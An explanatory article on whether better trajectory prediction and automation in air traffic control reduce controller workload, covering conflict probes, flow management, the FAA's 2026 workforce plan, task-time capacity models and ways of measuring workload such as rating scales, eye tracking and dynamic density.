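# Airspace Prediction, Automation and Air Traffic Controller Workload

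## What controllers do and where prediction enters their work

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in an orderly stream from one airport to the next. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides this service from three kinds of facility: towers, which handle the runways and the air close to an airport; approach controls, which handle arrivals and departures over a wider area; and en route centres, which handle the long stretch in between. All of this work depends on anticipating where aircraft will be. Controllers do much of this in their heads, but for decades computers have done some of it through trajectory prediction, in which software calculates where an aircraft will be, at what height and when, from its flight plan, its current track and the forecast wind.

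Aviation authorities and software makers expect better prediction to reduce controllers' workload. It could do so in two quite different ways, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other. A tool at the controller's position might take over part of the job, such as looking for aircraft on converging paths. Or a forecast might go to a traffic manager, who does not speak to pilots but reroutes or delays flights to keep controllers from being overloaded.

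### The sector team

One controller or a small team handles each block of airspace, called a sector. At an en route sector, the radar controller watches the radar display and talks to the pilots. When there is enough traffic, a second person, the radar associate (or "D-side"), joins to plan and coordinate. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the agency's handbook for controllers, also provides for a coordinator and an assistant who manages flight data. These roles are loosely divided, and the whole team is responsible for the sector's safety. The tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them.

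When an airliner nears a sector boundary, the controller of the sector it is leaving offers a handoff, the transfer of responsibility to the next sector, which usually takes a keystroke at each end. The pilot changes frequency and checks in by radio. Meanwhile, the team in the new sector compares the flight's path with those of the aircraft already there, looking for conflicts, which are predicted cases of two aircraft coming closer than the required minimum. In most en route airspace that minimum is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. If there is a conflict, the radar controller gives one aircraft a new altitude, heading or speed and listens to the pilot repeat the instruction. One of the two controllers types the change into the computer. If the flight is descending towards a busy airport, one of them also has to fit it into a line with arrivals from other directions, mostly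 by slowing some aircraft down and lengthening the paths of others. The flight leaves the sector with another handoff and a radio call sending the pilot to the next frequency.

The radar associate's less visible share of this work includes telephoning neighbouring sectors, arranging the handoffs that the computer cannot do, and making "point outs", which warn a neighbouring sector that an aircraft will cross a corner of that sector's airspace without changing frequency. The associate also keeps the flight records up to date and listens to the radio when nothing more urgent needs doing.

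Of the dozen tasks the FAA lists for the en route radar position, two (ensuring separation and scanning the display) clearly involve looking for conflicts. Most of the others involve talking, typing or transferring aircraft. The list gives no timings, and scanning may well take more effort than all the typing, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of effort. It still sets a rough limit on how much a conflict-finding tool could help, because even a perfect one would leave the radio calls and handoffs unchanged.

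### Task load, workload and capacity

Task load means the demands that traffic places on a controller through the number of aircraft, conflicts and radio calls. Workload means the effort a particular controller needs to meet those demands, which also depends on skill, tools and fatigue. Fifteen aircraft cruising level on parallel routes might be easy for a controller with ten years' experience in the sector. If the same aircraft were weaving around thunderstorms, the task load would be higher, and if the controller were also at the end of a sixth consecutive shift, the workload would be higher still.

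The distinction between task load and workload matters because forecasts can only predict task load. Software can estimate how many aircraft will be in a sector at a given time, but it cannot directly predict how hard the controller on duty will find them. Authorities therefore rely on sector capacity, the amount of traffic a sector may accept, which they usually set by the workload it causes and then express as a count of aircraft. In the United States this count is called the Monitor Alert Parameter, and a forecast above it prompts a traffic manager to examine the sector. When traffic managers call a sector "overloaded", they generally mean that the predicted number of aircraft exceeds a fixed number, which does not establish that the controller would have struggled.

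### How far ahead, and for whom

Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. Two minutes before they meet, they are 30 miles apart and on the same screen, but twenty minutes before, they are 300 miles apart, probably in different sectors and quite possibly under different centres. Look-ahead time, or how far ahead a prediction reaches, therefore does much to determine who can use it.

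| Forecast | Look-ahead time | Who receives it | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | A few minutes or less | Radar controller | Turn, climb or descend an aircraft at once |
| Conflict probe | Up to about 20 minutes | Sector team, chiefly the radar associate | Test a change of route or height, then arrange it |
| Metering | Tens of minutes | Traffic managers, who run the schedule; controllers, who see the resulting times | Slow a flight or lengthen its path so that it crosses a point on time |
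| Flow management | Hours to months | Traffic managers and airlines | Change routes or departure times |

Conflict alert is the last of these to act and the hardest to ignore. The FAA's glossary, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Conflict Alert*, defines it as a function that alerts radar controllers to existing or pending situations requiring their "immediate attention/action". Controllers use it as a safety net rather than to plan traffic.

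The conflict probe is a planning tool. American centres have one in the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST), which the FAA describes in another part of the handbook, *Section 1. ERAM* (ERAM is the centres' main computer system). The probe builds each expected path from the current flight plan, forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and radar tracking. It then compares the paths with one another and with closed or restricted airspace. Controllers can also test a change before giving it to the pilot, which the FAA calls trial planning. The "current plan" behind a prediction may include clearances that the controller has not yet issued, so the prediction also depends on what the team has typed in.

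According to the glossary entry in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, the probe's red alerts mark a predicted miss distance of 5 nautical miles or less, yellow alerts mark one between 5 and about 12, and blue alerts mark a conflict with airspace. A yellow alert therefore concerns two aircraft that will keep the legal distance if the forecast is right. This margin makes sense because forecasts are often somewhat wrong, but it gives controllers more alerts to check. The FAA instructs them to scan the tool actively and evaluate each alert. The probe saves controllers some searching but adds some checking, and which takes more effort is a question for experiments.

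Staffing also matters, because the FAA assigns planning with EDST to the radar associate. A controller working a sector alone has to handle both EDST and the radio. The radar associate is then absent when the remaining controller has the least attention to spare for planning, unless the sector is so quiet that this makes little difference.

Metering assigns each aircraft a time to cross a particular point so that arrivals reach an airport evenly spaced. Software computes the schedule and traffic managers supervise it, but sector controllers have to use speed changes and turns to meet it, so the forecast creates a task for them. Any benefit goes largely to the controllers working the last sectors before the runway, who would otherwise have to space out bunched arrivals.

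Flow management is done furthest ahead of the traffic, and its work never appears on the sector controller's screen. Traffic managers compare forecast demand with what sectors and airports can handle, then hold flights on the ground, reroute them or, months ahead, negotiate over airline schedules. Controllers do not notice a successful flow forecast, and its benefit is especially hard to measure because there is no record of the overloads it prevented.

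### How much the machine does

These tools differ in look-ahead time and in level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from showing information to advising to acting by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the ten-level scale that most later work on controllers uses. At level 1 the computer offers no help with a decision. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and reports afterwards, with less and less obligation to tell the human, until at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

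They also separated four things that a machine might do at any of these levels: gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry the action out. This second distinction is more useful for air traffic. A conflict probe is highly automated in analysis, since it computes every path and compares every pair. It is near the bottom of the scale for choosing an action, because the controller devises the change of altitude and the software only checks it. A tool that proposed the change would be at level 4, and one that also sent it to the cockpit when the controller pressed a button would be at level 5. All three tools could use the same trajectory predictions, so better prediction does not by itself determine how much of the controller's job the machine takes over.

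Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging any design first by its effect on the human operator, including mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They did not assume that the effect would be good, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new demands for coordination.

### What the FAA expects

The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, published in May 2026 and covering the years to 2028, proposes to move the national airspace from a "purely reactive and tactical" design to a strategic one. The FAA describes the new design as SMART, which is also the name of its new system for planning traffic ahead. It expects the design to raise throughput, make the airspace less complex and "reduce controller workload, stress, and fatigue".

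Later in the document, the FAA makes a second workload claim, about electronic flight strips and text messaging between controllers and pilots. These replace paper and speech, and neither is a prediction tool. The FAA discusses prediction separately, in a passage on machine learning and "digital twins", which are simulated copies of the airspace. It wants to use them to model traffic well before the day of departure and balance demand where space is short. This is flow management, which has the longest look-ahead times. The FAA supports neither claim with a measurement of workload, so both are forecasts, though perhaps one should not expect measurements in a staffing document.

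The plan also sets a contested target of 12,563 controllers, down from 14,633. In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training, of whom roughly 1,000 had certified elsewhere and were learning a new facility. The FAA lowered its "availability factor", an allowance for the time controllers lose to leave, training and other duties, from 2.14 to 1.87. If targets scale in proportion to that factor, this change alone would lower the target to about 12,800, which accounts for most of the reduction. The FAA does not say it cut the target because it expects new technology to do some of the work.

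The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, disputes the new target. It told Tuquero (2026), in *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*, that it had no part in developing the plan, and it has called the staffing model behind the target "the root cause of the staffing crisis we now face". According to AvBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*, the union traces the present shortage to a similar plan twelve years earlier. The disagreement is partly about method. The FAA's model calculates staffing needs from traffic data. The union prefers a model that a joint FAA and union group developed, which starts from the hours controllers must staff on a typical busy day and draws on surveys of facility managers. A 2025 National Academies review, ordered by Congress, found that the joint model's targets would raise the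 number of certified controllers by roughly 30 per cent. The review committee still favoured the FAA's model because, it said, the joint model cannot project future needs from forecast traffic.

NATCA and the FAA agree that controllers are stretched. NATCA (2025) reported that more than 41 per cent of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. FAA figures show that overtime rose from 1.7 per cent in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2025, and the agency acknowledges that this much overtime causes fatigue and burnout. Relief may come from changes other than new software. *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026) put the intake for fiscal 2026 at 2,235 trainees, slightly above the plan's goal. *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026) reported that an October agreement with the union also brought new procedures for scheduling and time tracking.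 These changes will make the FAA's claim hard to check. If controllers are less tired in 2028, the cause might be better forecasts, but it could just as easily be more colleagues and better schedules. Margaret Wallace, who teaches aviation management at the Florida Institute of Technology, told Tuquero that "everything depends on what kind of technology they plan to introduce".

Confirming that a prediction tool at the controller's position reduces workload would require, at minimum, a comparison in which similar controllers handle the same traffic with and without the tool, spend less effort with it, and miss no more conflicts. For a forecast sent to a traffic manager, the evidence would have to show that the forecast identified a sector that would otherwise have been overloaded, that someone acted on it in time, and that the diverted flights did not overload controllers in neighboring sectors.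 In both cases, the reduction in workload would also have to outweigh any increase in the time controllers spend handling traffic. The FAA wants to raise that time from about four hours in an eight-hour shift to more than five, and making each hour a tenth easier would not offset working a quarter more hours.

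## Why better prediction should reduce workload, and why it might not

Fifteen aircraft in a sector make 105 possible pairs. A controller can dismiss most pairs at a glance because the two aircraft are at different heights or already flying apart, but has to keep rechecking the others as traffic climbs, descends and enters the sector. A conflict probe makes these comparisons continuously and lists the few pairs that may come too close, so a controller who relies on the list does less searching.

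The probe should also find many conflicts sooner, when they are easier to fix. An airliner cruising at 480 knots needs a turn of only about 2 degrees to be 5 nautical miles off its original line after 20 minutes, but about 12 degrees to be that far off after three. With more time, the controller can test the small turn on the computer, give one instruction and move on. A conflict found late might need instructions to both pilots, then another call to each to put them back on route.

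A forecast used before traffic reaches a sector reduces the number of aircraft a team handles, rather than the effort each aircraft takes. Suppose it shows 20 aircraft at five o'clock in a sector that can take 16. A traffic manager can delay or reroute some of them, which uses more of the airlines' time or fuel, or the centre can split the sector between two teams, which needs more controllers. Either way, the original team avoids the peak without having to learn a new tool or change how they work.

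Both arguments are reasonable. Their strength depends on how much of a controller's time goes to work that prediction can remove and how often the predictions are right.

### What fills a controller's time

Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, treat workload as the share of the controller's time that tasks occupy. For each kind of task they multiply how long it takes by how often it comes up. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is:

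$$G = G_b + \tau_t\frac{N}{T} + \tau_r\frac{N}{P} + \tau_c\frac{B\,N(N+1)}{Q}$$

Here G is the share of time occupied and N is the average number of aircraft in the sector. The four terms are:

- Background work, G_b, such as setting up displays and reading weather forecasts, which stays the same however many aircraft there are.
- Work per aircraft, such as accepting the handoff, answering the first call and looking over the route. It takes τ_t seconds for each aircraft, and an aircraft takes a time T to cross the sector.
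- Recurring checks, such as scanning the traffic and confirming that each aircraft is doing what its pilot agreed to do. They take τ_r seconds per aircraft and come round every P seconds.
- Conflict work, at τ_c seconds per conflict. Q is the sector's volume, and B depends on how fast aircraft approach one another and how close counts as too close.

Conflict work grows roughly with the square of the aircraft count, because doubling the traffic doubles both the number of aircraft and the number of others each might conflict with. The formula has N + 1 because the count fluctuates around its average. For a fixed count, the term is N². The formula uses the same average task times for every controller, so its result is closer to task load than to an individual controller's effort.

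For a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, Welch and colleagues used 50 seconds per conflict, 15 seconds per aircraft over a 20-minute crossing, 2 seconds per aircraft every five minutes, and a tenth of the controller's time for background work. The total reaches 0.80 of the controller's time at 16 aircraft, about the peak that real sectors of that size handle. They took 0.80 as the limit because controllers in simulations by D. K. Schmidt in the 1970s called a sector full at about that level, though other researchers put the limit nearer 0.70. When they compared the calculated capacities with traffic in 455 sectors, mostly in the north-eastern United States, only ten sectors had peaks above the calculated figure. Most of the sectors were far from full, so the comparison tested little besides the upper limit.

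The next example uses round numbers that do not describe any real sector. Fifteen aircraft each take 12 minutes to cross the sector. Each one takes 20 seconds of the controller's time once, plus 3 seconds every five minutes. Conflicts take up 0.0006 × 15², or 13.5%, of the controller's time, and background work takes 10%.

| Share of time occupied | 15 aircraft, no tool | Tool halves conflict work | Same tool, 12 alerts an hour to check | Same tool, no alerts to check, 16.4 aircraft |
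|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Work per aircraft | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.456 |
| Recurring checks | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| Conflicts | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Checking alerts | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Halving the conflict work lowers the total from 0.80 to 0.73. Twelve false alerts an hour that take 20 seconds each to check bring it back to 0.80. Conflict work of 0.135 is about eight minutes in each hour, or roughly ten conflicts at 50 seconds each, so little more than one false alert per real conflict cancels the gain. The 20-second checking time is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If a practised controller could dismiss a false alert in 5 seconds, the same twelve would add only 0.017 and most of the reduction would remain.

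### How much of the work is about conflicts

How much time a conflict tool can save depends on the size of the model's conflict term, which differs by a factor of about three between two versions of the model. With the 2007 values, conflict work takes about 38% of the controller's time at 16 aircraft, more than any other kind of work, so halving it would free almost a fifth of that time.

Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, fitted a revised model to far more data, using daily peaks on 8,922 sector-days from the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 continental US centres. In this model, recurring work is roughly five times as large as conflict work when the average sector is at capacity. Conflict work takes only about 0.11 of the controller's time, so halving it would free 0.06, close to the figure in the worked example. Recurring work increases when aircraft are changing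 height, by 44 per cent if all of them are. Conflict work dominates only in very small sectors near capacity, such as those below 2,000 cubic nautical miles.

The 2015 result is probably the better guide. It rests on more sectors, and Welch found 38 other sets of values that fitted almost as well, all of which gave recurring work the largest share. But both studies inferred task times from the number of aircraft that sectors had handled, rather than by timing controllers, and this method counts any work that grows in step with traffic as "recurring". Welch also had to assume that background work is zero at peak times. The FAA's own limits may also have held down some of the peaks, although Welch gives reasons to think this effect was modest.

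Welch and colleagues class scanning for conflicts, the job a probe most obviously takes over, as a recurring check. A tool that let controllers scan less could therefore reduce workload more than the conflict term suggests. If it halved the recurring checks in the worked example, it would free another 0.075. But controllers remain responsible for separation, and the FAA tells them to scan the probe's display as well, so many may add this to their usual scanning instead of replacing it. Those who do scan less risk complacency, which means checking the tool less than its reliability warrants.

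It is also unclear whether a probe would halve conflict work. The 50 seconds cover finding the conflict, turning an aircraft, checking that the turn does not cause a second conflict, and putting the aircraft back on route. A probe finds conflicts and trial planning helps with the second-conflict check, but the controller still has to talk to the pilot and type in the change. Welch concluded that recurring tasks, such as monitoring, spacing and metering, were the best candidates for automation, and that conflict tools were worth having mainly in small sectors.

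### Early warnings are less certain

Airliners in cruise normally hold a constant airspeed, so their speed over the ground changes with the wind. If the forecast wind is wrong, the predicted position drifts further from the real one every minute. Sideways errors don't build up this way, because the pilot or autopilot steers back to the planned track. Paielli and Erzberger (1997), in *Conflict Probability Estimation For Free Flight*, report that the error along the track typically grows at 15 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per minute. After 20 minutes it reaches 5 nautical miles, the usual minimum distance between aircraft en route. Errors grow faster in climbs and descents.

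Their paper has a formula for the probability that two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other, given how far apart the software expects them to pass. The table applies it to two aircraft at the same height whose paths cross at right angles, using their typical cruise errors.

| Minutes before the aircraft are closest | Chance of a conflict if the forecast is a collision | Chance of a conflict if the forecast is a 10-mile miss |
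|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 94% | 3% |
| 20 | 67% | 16% |
| 30 | 49% | 23% |

A controller who acted on every collision predicted 20 minutes ahead would be moving aircraft unnecessarily a third of the time. Ignoring the predicted 10-mile misses is not safe either, because about one in six would become a real conflict. If there were ten predicted 10-mile misses for every predicted collision, which is only a guess, about two of the eleven pairs would become real conflicts. A tool that listed all eleven would therefore be wrong about most of them, while one that listed only the predicted collision would miss most of the real conflicts.

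A pair of aircraft that the probe overlooks at 20 minutes is not yet in danger. The software recalculates as the aircraft get closer and the error shrinks, so the probe should catch most of these pairs at ten minutes or five, though the controller loses some of the early warning. Paielli and Erzberger describe the same trade-off for the manoeuvre itself. Acting early adds less distance to the flight, but acting late makes it clearer whether a manoeuvre is needed and which one. Designers can choose a balance between early warnings and false ones, but they need better forecasts to get more early warnings without more false ones. This is the strongest reason to expect better prediction to reduce workload. In the formula, halving the rate at which the error grows makes a 20-minute prediction about as good as a 10-minute one is now.

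Those error figures are from the 1990s, and Paielli and Erzberger expected better wind forecasts to reduce them. Climbs and descents remain difficult to predict. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) reports distance errors of 4 to 5 nautical miles for the Boeing 737-800, one of the most common airliners. The method tracks many possible versions of each flight. Increasing the number of versions from 50 to 1,600 cut the error in climb from 5.1 to 4.1 nautical miles, but using 3,200 made no further difference. More computing will not remove the remaining error, which presumably comes from things like the aircraft's weight and how its crew flies the climb.

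*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the FAA, reports that controllers generally thought the conflict probe of the time produced too many false or nuisance alerts. It pools 12 studies of people working with imperfect automated aids and estimates that an aid has to be right about 65 per cent of the time before it improves performance. This threshold is very rough, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 72 per cent. The probe met it when it got credit for all the pairs of aircraft it correctly left alone, but fell short when it got none. I would put more weight on the second score, because it helps a controller little when the software raises no alert about two aircraft nobody would have worried about.

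Controllers may also make up for poor predictions with extra effort until they have no attention to spare. Mercer, Bienert and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a NASA simulator for *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*.

### Thinning the traffic upstream

In the worked example, sending one of the 15 aircraft elsewhere lowers the total from 0.80 to 0.75, which is most of the reduction from halving the conflict work. This removes all the work that came with that aircraft, including the radio calls and the handoff, and nobody has to check an alert.

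However, most of this work moves to another controller. Suppose one sector has 18 aircraft and its neighbour has 6, with the same task times as before. The first controller is busy 0.97 of the time, well past the limit, and the second 0.35. If a traffic manager reroutes aircraft so that each sector has 12, both controllers are busy 0.64 of the time. Their combined work falls by only 3 per cent, because levelling the traffic removes some conflicts but no handoffs or checks. The benefit is that the first controller is no longer overloaded. If the neighbour already had 15 aircraft, the same reroute would move the overload to the neighbour.

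Upstream forecasts can tolerate errors that would ruin a conflict probe. If one flight reaches a sector three minutes early and another three minutes late, the count may hardly change. Errors that affect many flights together, which thunderstorms often cause, do not cancel out. Storms also make each aircraft harder to handle. Cho, Welch and Underhill (2011), in *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather*, extended the task-time model to include the higher conflict rate when storms squeeze aircraft into less airspace and the recurring work that rerouting adds. If a storm closed half the sector in the worked example, the conflict term alone would cut the sector's capacity from 15 aircraft to about 13.

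A fixed limit of 15 would then be wrong even if the forecast count were perfect. The limits have problems in clear weather too. Welch and colleagues found that the most common FAA limits were 15 or 16 aircraft for sectors of every size, which is too many for small sectors and too few for large ones. Welch traced the problem to the underlying formula, which considers only how long aircraft take to cross a sector and so accounts only for handoff work. Local managers can adjust the limits, but where they have not, a traffic manager may delay flights to protect a large sector that could have handled them, and do nothing for a small one that is about to be overloaded.

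Forecasting something closer to the work itself might help. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes forecasts of how many pairs of aircraft would be interacting in a sector 30 and 45 minutes later. At both ranges, these forecasts were better than a forecast of the aircraft count at predicting the number of interacting pairs that software later identified. This is encouraging but not surprising, since a forecast of pairs should be better at predicting pairs. The number of pairs stood in for workload, so the comparison does not show whether controllers would have found the flagged periods harder.

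### Where the relief goes

If a tool does free 0.07 of a controller's time, the sector could take about 16.4 aircraft, 9 per cent more traffic, before the controller is as busy as without the tool (last column of the worked example). Authorities usually set sector capacity by workload, so a tool that reduces the work per aircraft also gives them a reason to raise the limit. Welch's report treats this as the purpose of automation and measures the benefits in extra capacity. Airlines and passengers would gain from fewer delays, but the controller would be just as busy, with more aircraft to track.

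Extra traffic can use up the gain only where flights are waiting to fill the space. Even on the busiest days of the year, the median daily peak in Welch's data was 13 aircraft, and lack of demand explained nearly all the peaks below that. Controllers in those sectors would probably keep the relief, unless managers combined two quiet sectors under one team, but these controllers already had time to spare. The busiest sectors, where a tool would help most, are also where extra traffic is most likely to use up the gain.

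Longer hours at the radar could also use up any reduction in workload. The FAA's workforce plan reports that average "time on position" fell from 4.68 hours per shift in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. The agency wants to raise it to more than five hours, and thinks scheduling software could do this, since facility managers now draw up the schedules by hand. Controllers are available but not on position for an average of 2.3 hours per shift, not including an hour for meals and breaks. Some of that time is surely slack, but some of it may let controllers recover between busy periods.

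Going from four hours to five would leave the day's total workload unchanged only if each hour were 20 per cent lighter. In the worked example, that means a drop from 0.80 to 0.64. A tool that eliminated conflict work entirely would reach only 0.67. Traffic managers could reach 0.64 by cutting the peak from 15 aircraft to 12, but the same plan aims to increase throughput.

Controllers could still benefit from spending more time on position each day if it let the FAA drop their sixth workday. Five hours on position on each of five days adds up to 25 hours a week, only one more than four hours on each of six days. The FAA does present better scheduling as an alternative to heavy overtime. It also expects modern systems to cut administrative work and so "support increases in time on position", which means it already plans to use some of the time its new tools save for more hours of controlling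 traffic.

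## How workload is measured

To find out whether a prediction tool makes the work easier, researchers have to measure workload, which only the controller experiences. They can ask controllers to rate it, time their actions, record signals from their bodies, or calculate from the traffic how hard the work should be. These methods often give different results, so a tool may seem to reduce workload by one measure but not by another.

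### Asking the controller

The most widely used scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, and researchers combine the six scores into one. Each score covers the whole task, so a controller who had 35 easy minutes and five frantic ones must merge them from memory, and two controllers may do so quite differently.

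Researchers can also ask controllers to rate their workload during the run. With the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), the controller gives a single number every few minutes, usually from 1 to 5. With the FAA's equivalent, the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), the controller presses a number on a keypad when prompted at regular intervals. Researchers can then compare changes in workload with changes in traffic. However, the ratings add a small task, which is least welcome when the controller is busiest, and researchers have to guess whether a controller missed a prompt because of overload or forgetfulness.

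Controllers' own ratings of their workload are easy to collect, and no other measure records how the work felt. Their main fault is that experienced controllers use very little of the scale. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025) had 18 licensed Swedish controllers each complete a light, a moderate and a heavy exercise of about 40 minutes. Every three minutes a tone sounded and the controller rated their workload aloud from 1 to 10. On this scale, adapted from the Cooper-Harper scale, 1 to 3 means that the controller can handle the situation without major disturbance, 4 to 6 that they can cope only by taking measures that reduce capacity, and 7 to 9 that they can cope only with a reduced grasp of the traffic.

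The researchers and an operational expert also drew up a points system for events such as handoffs and conflicts. The three exercises scored 142, 221 and 538 points, so by this measure the heavy one was nearly four times as demanding as the light one. Even in the heavy exercise, 80 per cent of the ratings were 3 or lower. Skill surely explains part of this, since the controllers had nearly 20 years' experience on average. Lemetti and colleagues also suspect that people understate their workload to look competent. They counted every rating from 4 upwards as "high" because so few were above 4.

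If controllers in a test rate their workload 2 without the tool, the tool can lower that rating only to 1, so a finding of "no effect on workload" may only mean that the exercise was too easy.

### Timing the controller

Workload can be estimated from controllers' behaviour without asking for their opinion, and control centres already record much of that behaviour. Radio time, the share of each hour a controller spends talking with pilots, rises with traffic. But a controller may be silent while thinking hard about a conflict, and sending text messages to the cockpit would reduce radio time without necessarily reducing the thinking required.

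Controllers who have fallen behind tend to take longer to accept handoffs, since they don't have to accept an aircraft as soon as the neighbouring sector offers it. But a controller with plenty of time may also wait, because the aircraft is still minutes from the boundary.

Researchers can measure workload by putting a question on the controller's screen and timing the answer, on the theory that a controller with little attention to spare will answer slowly. In a simulation of arrivals at Phoenix, *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) timed how long the controller took to press a "ready" button and then how long the answer took. Timing these separately is sensible because the wait before the button press shows when the controller could spare a moment, while the time to answer also depends on how hard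 the question is.

Errors matter most for safety but are a poor guide to workload. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that controllers respond to harder traffic by working harder, which keeps their performance up. Two designs with equally good safety records might therefore leave controllers with very different amounts of spare capacity.

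Another approach is to count instructions. In *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025) used three months of records from London Middle, a sector above some of Europe's busiest airports, where most aircraft are climbing or descending. They trained a model to predict, from a snapshot of the traffic, how many changes of heading, height or speed the controller would order in the next ten minutes. Its predictions were off by 1.83 instructions on average, compared with 3.44 for a simple rule that predicted one instruction for every aircraft not yet cleared to its exit height.

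Most of that improvement did not come from the relationships between aircraft, which the model was designed to capture. A standard statistical method that considered each aircraft on its own was off by only 1.87. The newer model was clearly better only in the busiest tenth of cases, where it typically predicted two instructions too few, compared with nearly four too few for the standard methods. That gain is useful because these cases matter most for overload.

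Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the count is an imperfect measure even of task load, since a controller may solve a difficult problem with three well-chosen instructions or give three routine ones. They therefore removed aircraft from the snapshot one at a time and recorded how far the predicted total fell, to estimate each aircraft's share of the demand. They intend this for training and for redesigning airspace, but it would presumably also help a traffic manager choose which flight to reroute.

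### Signals from the body

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Lemetti and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Sciaraffa and others recorded 35 controllers during 45-minute exercises. Experts designed each exercise to have 15 minutes each of low, medium and high workload, and software distinguished the three levels from EEG alone with 84 per cent accuracy. Because these levels came from the design of the exercise, the software was strictly recognising task load rather than workload. Some researchers have also used an EEG signal to switch automation on.

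Eye trackers are less intrusive, because a camera under the screen records the eyes. Pupils generally widen with mental effort, and people blink less. Navia and colleagues gave 24 university students an hour's practice, then had them handle six or twelve aircraft in 16-minute simulations. The students rated their workload on a seven-point version of ISA every two minutes and filled in the NASA-TLX after each run. With twelve aircraft, both ratings went up, the students blinked less often, and their pupils widened from 3.41 to 3.44 millimetres.

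The change in pupil size was about 1 per cent, and ordinary differences between the students were ten times as large. The effect was consistent enough to show up in averages, but nobody could tell from one person's pupils how hard that person was working. Light also changes pupil size, and Navia and colleagues worked in a windowless room at constant brightness.

Their correlations look much stronger. Across the six traffic conditions, the ISA ratings had a correlation of −0.94 with blinks and 0.89 with pupil size. Each correlation is calculated from six pairs of averages, which hide nearly all the variation between people, and the plausible range for the blink correlation runs from −0.54 to −0.99. The abstract's statement that the eye measures account for "up to 94%" of the variance in workload appears to come from reading the correlation as a percentage. The share of variance is usually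 the square of the correlation, which here is 88%.

Blink rate is also hard to interpret because people blink less when they are busy and more when they are tired, so a controller who is both might blink at a normal rate. A related problem is that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish a controller with too little to do from one with too much, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 articles.

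Researchers in this field have long used heart measures, often heart rate variability, which is the variation in time between heartbeats. It tends to shrink under stress, and a chest strap can record it. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, earlier work mostly compared groups, such as one shift with another, and did little to track an individual controller's state from moment to moment.

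### Calculating workload from the traffic

None of these measures is available before the traffic arrives. A traffic manager deciding at three o'clock whether controllers can handle a sector's traffic at five has only the forecast, and the simplest measure it provides is the number of aircraft. This count is a reasonable start. Pang and colleagues cite an FAA simulation in which each additional aircraft in an en route sector raised the controllers' workload rating by about 0.3 points.

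The standard refinement is "dynamic density", a weighted sum of traffic features:

$$D = w_0N + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

N is the number of aircraft. Each x counts a feature that makes traffic harder to handle, such as aircraft changing height or heading, or pairs that are close together. Each w is the weight of that feature. With invented weights of 1 per aircraft, 0.5 per aircraft changing height and 2 per close pair, a sector with twelve aircraft in level flight and well apart scores 12. A sector with twelve aircraft, eight of them climbing or descending, and three close pairs scores 22, although a limit based on the number of aircraft alone would treat the two sectors alike.

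To fit the weights, researchers divide recorded traffic into short intervals, count the features in each one, and note how busy the controller was, based on either a rating or observed activity. Regression then finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between D and the recorded busyness. *Dynamic Density* (Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues, 1998), the NASA report that set out the metric, compared fitted weights with equal weights and with weights based on people's judgement of each feature's importance. The fitted weights predicted controllers' activity best. Any fitted formula has an advantage on the data used to fit it, so new traffic or a new sector is a fairer test.

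Pang and colleagues explain why the individual weights are somewhat unreliable. Traffic with more varied speeds and headings also has more conflicts, so the features tend to rise together. This makes it hard for the regression to separate their effects, though the weighted total may still predict workload well.

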